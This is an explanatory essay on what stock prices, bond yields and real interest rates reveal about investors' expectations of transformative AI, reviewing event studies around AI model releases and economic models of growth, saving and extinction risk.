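The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares barely move on average around major model releases. There are good reasons to expect this, even though individual companies gain or lose a lot.

Gains and losses can cancel out in an index, as they partly do in the insurance example. In February 2026, the S&P 500 stood almost exactly where it had ended 2025, although software shares were a third below their peak. An investor watching only the index would have concluded that AI news didn't matter that month.

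A new AI model could raise or lower Nvidia's stock price. A better model may raise demand for chips, while a more efficient one may reduce it, as investors feared with DeepSeek. If the sample includes both kinds of release, the average reaction can be close to zero even when each release moves the stock. Investors also expect new models every few weeks, so many releases are little surprise.

Studies could also miss small but real reactions. The S&P 500 typically moves about 1% a day, so a study of 30 releases can reliably detect an average one-day reaction only if it is about 0.5% or larger, or roughly $300 billion of market value. For Nvidia, with daily noise of around 3%, the threshold is about 1.5%. If the window covers 15 days on either side of the release, the thresholds rise to about 3% for the index and 8.5% for Nvidia.

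If investors regularly took a new model as a sign that economic growth was about to multiply, the index's average reaction should be positive rather than flat, unless higher interest rates offset the gain. The share price reactions of individual companies fit a more modest belief, that AI is moving profits from some companies to others faster than investors had expected.

### Autumn 2026

AI use kept growing quickly in 2026. OpenRouter handled 26 trillion tokens in December 2025 and 483 trillion in the first 27 days of September 2026, according to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*. Some of that increase came from customers switching to OpenRouter from other services. But on 20 November the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.28% and lost all its gains for the year, according to Digital Journal's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Investors may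 have already expected the growth in AI use, or doubted that the listed companies would profit from it.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading while other technology shares fell, according to Digital Journal's *Tech takes a beating as AI trade comes unstuck despite Anthropic surge* (2026). The market model can't estimate an abnormal return for that day because Anthropic had no earlier share prices to show how its stock normally moves. The 17% gain also wasn't unusual. Since 1980, newly listed US companies have gained an average of nearly 20% on their first day.

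The split continued the following week. Deutscher (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* that shares in companies that supply AI's hardware and computing power were still falling on 25 November. Investors may have decided that AI developers would keep more of the profits and their suppliers less. A simpler possibility is that, before Anthropic was listed, people who wanted to invest in AI developers had to buy shares in companies connected with them, and some have now sold those shares to buy Anthropic itself.

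If investors were only switching between AI shares, the selling should be concentrated in companies whose shares had served as substitutes for Anthropic, and should fade within weeks. Nobody can test this with Borri and colleagues' published results, because their share price data end in March 2026. Ranking companies by their AI betas from before November would at least show whether the shares most closely tied to AI use fell furthest.

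The autumn's most precisely dated reaction came on 4 December, when Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells it computing power, fell more than 3% by midday in New York. International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026) attributes the fall to a report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled below its internal target. Before adjusting for moves in the wider market, a share with daily noise of 1.5% moves that much in either direction on about one ordinary day in 20. The report did not cover what OpenAI's models could do, so the fall suggests that investors were worried about how much customers would pay for them.

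## Do interest rates show that investors expect transformative AI?

Share price reactions to AI news mostly show which companies investors expect to earn more. A government bond pays the same whichever companies profit, so its yield depends on how much people value money later compared with money now, which transformative AI should change for everyone at once.

In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. People save less when they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so either expectation should reduce savings and raise rates.

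### The interest-rate formula

Economists write the link between growth, risk and the real interest rate as

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²σ²

r is the yearly real interest rate on a safe loan. ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate people would charge for waiting even if they expected to be no richer later. g is the yearly growth in what an average person consumes.

γ (gamma) is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. At γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. γ is one divided by the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, so people who are reluctant to move their spending from year to year have a high γ.

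δ (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of growth, a measure of how uncertain people are about it.

This example leaves out the uncertainty term for now and assumes ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and no risk of extinction. If people expect growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. If they expect 5%, it is 6%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add one point in either case. Expected growth of 30% would give a rate of 31%, whereas real rates never went above 5% in the data the essay uses.

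The uncertainty term has a minus sign because people fear a bad year more than they look forward to an equally good one, so they save as a precaution, which lowers the rate. In normal times the effect is tiny, 0.02 percentage points with γ = 1 and σ = 2%.

Uncertainty about growth can matter a great deal when γ is high. Suppose γ = 3, and news about AI raises expected growth by one point but also raises σ from 2% to 10%. The higher growth adds 3 points to the interest rate and the extra uncertainty subtracts 4.3, so the rate falls by 1.3 points even though people expect to be richer on average.

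### What a small chance of transformation does to the rate

The uncertainty term assumes that growth follows a bell curve, which is a poor fit when a technology may either transform the economy or not. Calculating the price of a bond directly works better in that case.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that growth jumps to 30% a year for 30 years, and that otherwise it stays at 2%. With 30% growth, people would end up thousands of times richer, and an extra $100 would mean almost nothing to them. Buyers of a 30-year bond would therefore pay only for the nine-in-ten chance that the money will be useful. This lowers the bond's price by about 10%, which raises its yearly interest rate by only 0.35 percentage points. A one-in-ten chance of extinction within 30 years has the same effect.

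| Chance of 30% growth | Average expected growth | Rate if that average were certain | Actual 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 9% | 10% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 16% | 17% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 30% | 31% | 31% |

Even investors who gave transformative AI a 50% chance would accept a rate of 5.3%, which is high but not absurd. Long-term interest rates can therefore show that investors aren't confident that transformative AI is coming, but not that they have dismissed it. Halperin made a similarly limited claim in the Mercatus Center interview, saying that markets don't seem to be predicting it "with any strong degree of confidence".

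### Have interest rates followed growth in the past?

In a 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using ten-year forecasts that Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters in 89 countries. Where governments sell inflation-linked bonds, the yield gives the real interest rate directly. Elsewhere, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk, because lenders charge more to governments that may not repay.

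In the inflation-linked sample, real rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected growth. In the larger sample of ordinary bonds, they were only 0.19 points higher. Comparing changes in expected growth with changes in real rates removes fixed differences between countries. In that comparison, a one-point rise in expected growth went with a rise in real rates of 0.2 to 1 points, averaging 0.53.

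If that average held from 2% growth to 30%, real rates would rise by about 15 percentage points. But the data come from a much narrower range. Chow and colleagues dropped as outliers any change in expected growth of more than half a percentage point between two surveys, although they report that most of the results hold when these changes are included.

Expected growth also explains little of the variation in interest rates. It accounts for 21% to 27% in the inflation-linked sample, but only about 1% in the larger sample and no more than 10% in any of the comparisons of changes. A one-point rise in a real rate is therefore weak evidence about growth on its own.

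Evidence on the growth that actually followed is even more limited. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, high real rates tended to come before decades of faster growth. But the US data on inflation-linked bonds begin in 1999, and the ten-year periods overlap (the ten years after 2001 share nine years with the ten years after 2002), so the US data contain little more than two separate decades. Populations were also ageing during these years, which may have lowered both growth and interest rates.

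Earlier economists had often found a weak or negative link. Andrews and Farboodi cite five such studies and note that the studies relied on shorter-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both. Short-term rates are a poor test because central banks raise them to slow the economy, so high rates can cause low growth for a few years. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the 2026 version of the paper by Chow and his co-authors still finds a positive link using longer-term rates.

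Nobody has good evidence on extinction risk and interest rates, because nobody can measure how the risk has changed. Chow and colleagues instead use studies of people who learn something about how long they will live. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how far interest rates would move if everyone faced the same danger.

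### Why real yields have risen since 2022

The 30-year real yield on US government bonds rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% on 31 March 2026, a level Halperin described as the highest in 20 or 25 years.

A rise of that size reduces today's value of a payment due in 30 years by about 29%. If AI alone had caused the rise, investors would have gone from seeing no chance of transformation or extinction within 30 years to seeing a chance of about 29%. But AI is unlikely to have caused most of the rise.

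The timing is one reason to doubt this. The same yield was below zero in March 2022, so it rose by more than 1.6 points in the nine months to December, and nearly all of that period came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was raising interest rates at the time to fight inflation, and Halperin thinks this is probably the main reason long-term rates have risen since the pandemic.

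Government deficits are the other common explanation for the rise in interest rates. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used four models to estimate, for each day, the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, once temporary disturbances have passed. On average, the estimates rose 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

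Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes in the three days around each of 52 pieces of budget news, such as cost estimates for new laws and surprising election results. The total was 0.23 points, or a fifth of the rise, even though official projections of US federal debt grew by about 20% of GDP over the period. They chose the list generously, so they regard a fifth as near the upper end of the share that budget news explains. The average daily change around budget news was too small to distinguish from zero.

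Central bank meetings don't explain the rise either, since the estimate fell on the days around them, as it did around AI model releases. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. But their method misses any change in investors' views on deficits, inflation or AI that happened gradually between the dated events.

Real rates have risen in many countries, which suggests that some causes are global. Christensen and Rudebusch mention several possible ones, including Asian exporters and oil producers holding fewer Western assets, and the cost of moving to low-carbon energy. Haver Analytics' *The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026) reports that forecasters and the Federal Reserve's model project that real rates across advanced economies will stay higher.

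Some of the rise may come from AI without reflecting any belief in 30% growth. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers, and Halperin thinks this is probably already pushing up rates, citing a bond sale by Meta of about $27 billion. A company will borrow for a data center if it expects enough revenue to repay the loan, which an ordinary technology boom could provide. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity, but only "modestly".

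During the last productivity boom, which lasted about eight years from the mid-1990s, US output per hour grew 3.6% a year, up from 1.7% before, according to Klein's *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026). Inflation-linked US bonds yielded around 4% at the end of the 1990s. Klein concludes that real rates in August 2026 were lower than they should be if a similar boom were coming. Investors may not expect even a repeat of the 1990s, or other changes since then, such as ageing populations, may be holding rates down.

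### Would people really save less?

Many readers doubt that people would borrow money to spend before the end of the world. Anyone who did would be ruined if the world didn't end, and most people would rather plan for a future in which they are still alive.

Interest rates rise even if people save only slightly less than they otherwise would, so the argument doesn't depend on a spending spree. It also doesn't require every household to pay attention. Chow and colleagues cite a model in which ordinary consumers are short-sighted but financial markets are not, and the expected change still affects interest rates. But this reply is weaker for extinction than for growth, because an investor who sells bonds for fear of extinction wouldn't be alive to benefit if it happened. Pension funds and insurers also have little reason to sell the long-term bonds they hold to match promised payments, since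 extinction would cancel those payments.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the formula treats economic growth as more of the same consumption, when growth also brings things that nobody could buy before. A tenth television is worth little, but if AI makes it possible to buy twenty more years of healthy life, people may want a great deal of money in that future, however rich they already are, and so have good reason to save now.

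Chow and colleagues largely accept this point. They cite the economist Philip Trammell, who showed that new goods can keep the value of extra money high even if consumption grows without limit. In that case, the prospect of a boom would leave interest rates unchanged, though the prospect of extinction would still raise them. This objection is hard to dismiss because nobody knows which kind of growth AI would bring, and Halperin himself expects both medical progress and new consumer goods.

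People may also judge their own consumption by what others have. If they cared only about this comparison, growth that made everyone equally richer would leave them no more satisfied, so they would have no reason to save less. Most people probably care about both their absolute and relative consumption, in which case rates would still rise, but by less than the formula predicts.

Another objection is that investors who expect transformative AI may have too little money to move interest rates much. Halperin says that people in San Francisco who expect a new industrial revolution are investing tens of billions of dollars on that belief. US government debt is about $30 trillion, roughly the country's yearly output, so even $30 billion would be only a thousandth of it. If everyone else expects ordinary growth, yields will mostly reflect that expectation.

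The essay replies that asset prices are roughly an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If AI makes only a small elite rich, the interest rate will reflect that elite's lack of need to save. This argument works if the future winners already own much of the world's wealth and know they will win, but not if the people who expect transformative AI are not yet rich. Those people could borrow to bet on higher rates, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow for that purpose.

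Chow and colleagues also argue that 30% growth would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy. Many workers may not expect such broad benefits. A worker who thinks AI will take away their wages has a strong reason to save more now, which would tend to push interest rates down.

### A race to own capital

Workers who save more because they fear AI could also push interest rates up, depending on what they do with the savings. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labor at some unknown date. From then on, the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns relative to other households when the AI arrives.

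Households in the model can buy capital or lend their money. Capital earns a return and also increases a household's claim on the future wages of AI, whereas lending earns only interest. Households will lend only if the interest makes up for the claim they give up, so interest rates have to rise far above the ordinary return on capital.

Maresca takes the likely arrival dates of transformative AI from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus forecasts give more weight to the next few years. He assumes that growth rises to 30% a year once transformative AI arrives. The model produces the following real interest rates in its first year, long before most of the possible arrival dates.

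| How households share AI's wages | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| In proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Heavily in favor of the richest | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The first row is close to Chow and colleagues' model without extinction risk. In that row, one-year rates stay near 3% because transformation is unlikely within a year, while 30-year rates roughly double. When households' shares of AI's wages depend on their wealth, even one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%.

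The households in this race all start with the same wealth and save at the same rate, so none of them gets ahead, and they would all be better off if they could agree to save less. Households that share AI's wages equally do save less, and for the first 5 to 12 years they consume more than the economy produces.

The model's weak point is its saving rate. Households competing for AI's wages start by saving around 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. Actual US saving is less than a fifth of national income. The model also assumes that every household believes the forecasters' dates and that the amount of AI labor is fixed. If companies could keep building data centers to run more AI workers, owning a large share on the first day would probably matter less.

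In 2026, US households are saving far less than 80%, and one-year real rates are far below 10%. Most households evidently either don't expect to lose their wages to the owners of AI within a few years or aren't acting on that expectation. A milder version of the race could still exist among investors, similar to Chen's account of people buying AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs. If they sold bonds to pay for the shares, bond yields would rise a little.

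Maresca has since reached the opposite result using different assumptions. In the 2026 model, described by Marginal Revolution, the arrival of transformative AI lowers the safe interest rate.

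## What do bond yields do when a new AI model is released?

Real yields have risen since 2022, but the rise is weak evidence about AI because so much else happened in those years. The release dates of new AI models allow a narrower test. If investors learn something on those dates that matters for the whole economy, yields should move. Andrews and Farboodi find that yields fall, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that progress in AI should raise them.

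### Thirty releases from four companies

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main model. The main window extends 30 trading days, or about six weeks, on either side of a release. Many summaries still describe the 2025 draft, which used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024.

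Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on TIPS fell too.

MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* correctly reports that yields fell but wrongly says that bond prices fell too. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so the mistake reverses the finding and makes it match the theory's prediction. Andrews told MIT Sloan that seeing yields decline was "very, very surprising".

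The average fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, but the leaks described earlier came a week or less before it. Investors may have picked up hints that nobody documented, or something other than the release may have started the fall.

The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. The table gives p-values corrected for the number of bonds tested. The random-dates columns show the permutation test, and the shifted-yields columns show the time-shift test.

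| Releases | Random dates, ±15 days | Random dates, ±30 days | Shifted yields, ±15 days | Shifted yields, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the forecast closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed it further away | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all 30 releases, only one of the four results is significant at the 5% level, and it comes from the 15-day window rather than the six-week window that Andrews and Farboodi prefer. The 2025 draft already used 15 days, so they didn't pick that length just because it worked on the new data. But a reader who would have accepted a result from either window should double the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078, above the 0.05 threshold.

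The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases that brought the forecast closer. Three of the four p-values for these releases are statistically significant. For the other 13 releases, yields did not change significantly on any bond.

A significant result in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, particularly when both are so small. Andrews and Farboodi's ranking test is more direct. For ten-year TIPS over the shorter window, the correlation between the forecast and yield rankings was 0.61 (1 would mean identical rankings), and the corrected p-value for all the bonds was 0.003. Over the longer window, the correlation fell to 0.22 and the corrected p-value rose to 0.441. Yields and forecasts moved together in the weeks closest to a release, but the test found no significant link over three months.

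Leaving out any single date changes the falls in yields little. That includes the most obvious candidate for skewing the result, 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and frightened investors bought Treasury bonds. Leaving out two or three dates never turns the fall across the 17 releases into a rise, though some combinations make it statistically insignificant.

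Andrews and Farboodi also allowed for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the mood of the news. Then they checked whether AI companies might be releasing models near events that move bonds anyway, by drawing the comparison dates only from central bank meetings, technology conferences, bond auctions, or the publication days of inflation, employment and retail sales figures. The falls in long-term bond yields around the 17 releases remained significant in all of these checks.

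### How much did investors change their minds?

Andrews and Farboodi use the interest-rate formula, in which an extra percentage point of expected growth raises rates by γ points, to infer how growth expectations changed when yields fell. They apply it to forward rates, the rates that today's bond prices imply for loans starting in the future. Real forward rates for loans starting at least ten years ahead fell by 0.098 points around the average release. With γ = 2, this implies that expected annual growth fell by 0.049 points.

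If expected growth didn't change, the formula instead implies that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, since a bond is worthless to its owner in both cases.

Greater uncertainty would also lower rates, but Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of it. In their model, doubt about the long-run growth rate compounds over time, so it should lower rates on distant loans more than on nearer ones. Lower expected growth should reduce all rates equally, and rates on loans 11 to 20 years ahead did fall by roughly equal amounts. Their test would miss one important kind of uncertainty, though. If AI makes people more likely to lose their jobs in any given year, the extra risk lowers all forward rates by about the same amount, just as lower expected growth does.

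The changes look implausibly large when added up. Thirty average releases would have lowered expected growth by 1.47 percentage points, from perhaps 2% a year to about 0.5%.

The reading based on extreme outcomes is no easier to believe. It implies that investors cut the yearly chance of such an outcome by 2.93 points, so they must have started with a chance of at least 2.93% a year, or about 59% over 30 years. By the formula, that belief alone would have added 2.93 points to real yields, but the entire 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

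Real yields also rose over the period. If AI releases did lower them by almost three percentage points, other causes must have raised them by about four.

Studies that count only the days closest to the releases find a much smaller total decline. Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates of the long-run real short-term rate each fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points across the three-day windows around AI news, about a tenth of the decline that the longer windows imply.

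PIMCO, a large bond manager, studied how the real interest rate on a five-year loan starting in five years changed on 43 AI model release days since January 2023. The rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points on those days and rose by about 200 on all other days. If it moves by about six basis points on an ordinary day, its total change over 43 ordinary days would be 100 or more in either direction only about 1% of the time. But PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for locking up their money, rather than from lower expected interest rates.

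The three-month windows probably exaggerate the total because they include so much other news. The sum also treats every release as separate news with its own lasting effect. OpenAI, xAI and Google released GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro within a week in November 2025, and investors may have seen the three as one piece of news. A total between a quarter of a point and one point fits better with everything else known about yields. With γ = 2, the lower figure implies that investors cut their growth forecasts by about an eighth of a point over three years.

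Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI releases move the prices of assets that have no direct link to AI. These price changes suggest that investors think AI matters beyond the technology industry. But the changes are small enough that they could come from ordinary revisions to expected growth, inflation or job security, so they don't show that anyone expects 30% growth or extinction.

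### Open and closed models

All the models on Andrews and Farboodi's main list are closed, meaning customers can use them only through services the developer controls. Björkegren added open-weight models, including those of Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 of them closed and 23 open. The table shows how Treasury yields changed from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, in basis points and relative to the trend.

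| Maturity | Closed releases | Open-weight releases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 | −4.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | −19.8 | +11.6 | 31.4 |
| 10 years | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 30 years | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |

For bonds of five years or more, the falls in yields after closed releases and the gap between closed and open releases are very unlikely to be luck by Björkegren's standard tests. The rises after open releases are less certain, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.13. The rises and falls nearly cancel, so the average reaction over all 47 releases is close to zero.

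Björkegren's results confirm that yields fell around closed-model releases, but they weaken the case that AI progress in general lowers yields. If the 47 releases had no net effect on yields, there is no large loss of confidence in growth to explain. Investors' beliefs may still have changed between releases, in periods that neither study examined.

The results also make it harder to interpret the sorting of releases by Metaculus forecasts. Forecasts of general AI moved similarly after open and closed releases, yet yields moved in opposite directions. Across the full list, Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that brought the forecast date closer and those that pushed it further away, between stronger and weaker models, or between Chinese and other open models. Mixing open and closed releases could hide a real link between yields and the forecasts. Among closed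 releases alone, yields seemed to fall further when forecasters moved the date closer, but the estimate is very imprecise.

Part of the contrast between open and closed models may be arithmetic. Yields ended the period somewhat higher than they began, so if they fell around closed releases, they must have risen on other days, and open releases cover many of those days. With 47 windows of 31 days in under three years, the average trading day falls inside two windows, which leaves few days outside any window for comparison.

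Björkegren partly addresses this problem by pooling the release dates and repeatedly splitting them into two groups at random. The real gap between open and closed releases was larger than nearly all the gaps from the random splits. It isn't clear how much weight this result deserves, because the test treats the dates as interchangeable, even though a few labs made most of the closed releases and others made most of the open ones.

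When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around the releases that brought the forecast closer, though the declines were less statistically significant. Their extended list leaves out Alibaba, Mistral and Google's open models.

Studies even date the same models differently. Andrews and Farboodi date Grok 1.5 to 15 May 2024, while Björkegren dates it to 28 March. For Gemini 2.0, they use 30 January 2025 and he uses 11 December 2024. Both gaps are about seven weeks, which is longer than the whole window in Björkegren's main test.

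### Slower growth, or a safer future

The simplest explanation is that AI releases make investors more pessimistic about growth. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that people may expect AI to disrupt the labor market so much that total consumption doesn't grow, but added that the study has no specific evidence for this. It would be strange if a better model made investors more pessimistic about growth, and stranger still if open models made them more optimistic.

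Investors might instead have become less worried about extinction, since each release of a useful and apparently safe model could reassure them even as it brought general AI closer. But a change in extinction risk moves the prices of all bonds due on the same date equally, and Andrews and Farboodi find that ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS at maturities of nine years and longer. Less fear of extinction could explain some of the rise in both, but not the extra gain in ordinary bonds.

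The extra gain probably reflects lower expected inflation, since inflation reduces the value of ordinary bonds but not of TIPS. Björkegren also found that expected inflation fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. For 30-year bonds, the gap between open and closed releases was 27 to 30 basis points for ordinary Treasuries and 15 to 18 for TIPS, so nearly half of the Treasury gap is unrelated to real growth or extinction.

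Lower inflation could lead the central bank to set lower interest rates. Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, has called AI "structurally disinflationary", and Christensen and Rudebusch explain that on this view the Federal Reserve could keep real rates lower for some time without overheating the economy. This would fit a fall in short-term real yields. But the last release in the study came before Warsh became chair, so investors could not have been reacting to his decisions.

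### Gains for people who don't set bond prices

Expected growth in total consumption could rise while the people who buy bonds expect slower growth in their own. Suppose AI's owners account for 40% of consumption and wage earners for 60%, and that wage earners' demand for safe savings determines bond yields. A new model raises the owners' expected consumption growth from 2% to 2.5% and lowers the wage earners' from 2% to 1.95%. Expected growth in total consumption rises from 2% to 2.17%, but with γ = 2, the safe interest rate falls by 0.1 percentage points.

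Maresca's 2026 model works in a similar way. People who depend on wages and can't invest in risky assets respond to AI by saving more, according to a passage quoted by the financial news company Blockworks. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, while bond yields fall at all maturities, but the effect is "muted".

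This fits the small total in Christensen and Rudebusch's three-day windows much better than a fall of three points does. It could also explain the contrast between open and closed models. The owner of a closed model controls who uses it and at what price, while an open model lets many companies share the gains, so wage earners might expect to do better after an open release.

Andrews and Farboodi find, however, that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares barely moved around releases, though the explanation requires shareholders to gain. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a higher required return on shares would push their prices down and could hide the gain. Wage earners also own few Treasury bonds directly, although their savings reach the bond market through banks and pension funds. Nobody has shown that these savings increase when a new model comes out.

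The flat share prices also fit poorly with Chen's idea that investors buy AI shares as insurance against displacement. Andrews and Farboodi note that a similar fear of disaster could raise bond prices, but in that case bonds and shares should have risen together.

### More saving by the rich

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models capital owners who value wealth for its own sake and so save a larger share as they get richer. In the long run, the interest rate in the model is

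R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth, θ is how much they value wealth itself, and ρ is impatience. If ρ is 4% and θW is one third, the rate is 3%. If the owners' wealth then triples, θW becomes 1 and the rate falls to 2%.

Andrews and Farboodi offer this as a reason for good AI news to lower yields. They relied on the first version of Caballero's paper, whose abstract stresses the rise in total saving. Caballero revised it on 15 July 2026, a week after they finished theirs. In the revised model, interest rates rise during the AI boom because companies need so much money to invest. Rates are lower only after the economy has built enough AI capital to keep its owners rich.

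If investors expected this sequence, real yields on short-term bonds would rise after good AI news while distant forward rates fell. Instead, TIPS yields fell at all maturities around releases that brought the forecast closer, and they fell most at short maturities, so the revised model doesn't explain the result. The original saving effect might, but it requires AI news to make the rich richer, and again the share indexes show no sign of this.

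People usually expect AI to raise interest rates because companies need money to invest in it. Reuters reported in *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) that technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt markets that year by early June, and that analysts thought this was partly why 30-year Treasury yields had reached their highest level since 2007 in May. MSCI is more doubtful in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). AI bonds push up Treasury yields most if investors treat the two as close substitutes, but the extra yield over Treasuries on many big technology companies' bonds has been growing, which makes them less like Treasuries.

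Borrowing can raise yields over a year without raising them on release days, because companies time bond sales to their need for money rather than to model releases. Good news can even reduce borrowing for a time, because some companies that expect better AI soon may wait to buy equipment that could become outdated. Andrews and Farboodi mention a 2007 model by the economist Raj Chetty with this effect, though the scale of AI investment since 2023 gives little sign that companies have been waiting.

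### Safer government debt

Treasury yields could also fall because investors think the US government is more likely to be able to pay its debts. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth helps the government's finances because tax revenue rises with incomes, while most spending does not. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion, but spending on programs such as Social Security and Medicare would fall by only $43 billion.

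Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the fundamental value of US government debt, which investors now value at about $32 trillion. They calculate that ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced this in (a technical note in the same article gives 101). They find that the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three-day windows around 17 AI releases and by 9 over fifteen-day windows. At 70 basis points for each 0.1 points of growth, a fall of 9 basis points means investors raised their growth forecast by only about 0.01 points. Unlike the pessimistic readings, this explanation requires neither a large change in beliefs nor a gloomy view of AI.

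However, a Treasury bond pays a fixed sum, so its owner gets no share of any extra tax revenue. The bond gains only if investors had feared that the government would default or let inflation erode the debt. Lower inflation could explain why ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS, but it can't explain why TIPS yields fell too.

A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price falls when default looks less likely. Andrews and Farboodi find that the price of five-year swaps on US government debt stayed close to its normal path around releases, apart from a few days early in the window. Five-year swaps might not reflect worries about the budget in the 2050s, but five-year Treasury yields also fell, and the swaps should show any change in default risk over those five years.

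Corporate bonds provide another check, because Treasury yields would have fallen more than corporate yields if only the government's finances had improved. Around the releases that brought the forecast closer, yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell along with Treasury yields, and the gap between the two narrowed slightly. But AI news could also have made companies look safer, which would lower corporate yields and hide some of the effect of better government finances.

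Open models are the hardest problem for the idea that yields fall because government debt becomes safer. A free model that makes companies more productive should raise tax revenue just as a closed one does, and so lower yields, but Björkegren found that yields rose when open models were released. Safer debt may explain part of the fall in ordinary Treasury yields, which is consistent with PIMCO's estimate of the term premium, but not the whole pattern.

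### Why yields don't rise after disappointing releases

Yields showed no significant change around the 13 releases that pushed the forecast further away, though bad AI news should raise yields if good news lowers them. None of these explanations accounts for this difference.

Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 releases weren't really bad news. Metaculus also has a forecast of the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. It rose by 0.5 percentage points on average around the 13 releases and by 1.3 points around the other 17. By this measure, the 13 were still encouraging, but less so than the others. However, the forecast had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise after that, so nearly all of this evidence comes from a few early releases.

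A simpler possibility is that the sample is too small to show the rise. With daily noise of six basis points, a yield's total change over 31 days has a standard deviation of about 33 basis points. The average over 13 releases then has a standard error of about nine basis points, even before allowing for overlapping windows. By the earlier rule of 2.8 standard errors, 13 releases could reliably reveal only a change of about 26 basis points or more.

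### Could it be chance?

Chance is still a serious possible explanation for these results. The p-value for all 30 releases is 0.078 after adjusting for the use of two windows. Andrews and Farboodi also made other choices, such as which companies to include and which Metaculus question to use, and the stronger result for the 17 releases depends on one of them.

The later analyses by Björkegren, Christensen and Rudebusch, Kung, Lustig and Paron and PIMCO are not separate confirmations, because they all cover largely the same releases and the same bond market. If yields happened to fall near those dates for other reasons, all of the analyses would show a fall.

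Releases after the first draft are better evidence. The longest sample in the 2025 draft ended in May, according to MIT Sloan, and eight of the 16 releases from 2025 came later. When Andrews and Farboodi analysed 2025 separately, yields fell around the releases that brought the forecast closer, as they had in 2022–23 and in 2024. Each period has too few releases for a precise estimate, but chance alone would not usually produce a fall in all three.

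## How much AI growth is built into share prices and company investment?

Researchers can estimate how much AI growth investors already expect by calculating the profits that would justify a company's share price. Company spending on data centers provides a second estimate of expected AI growth, since companies presumably expect to earn the money back.

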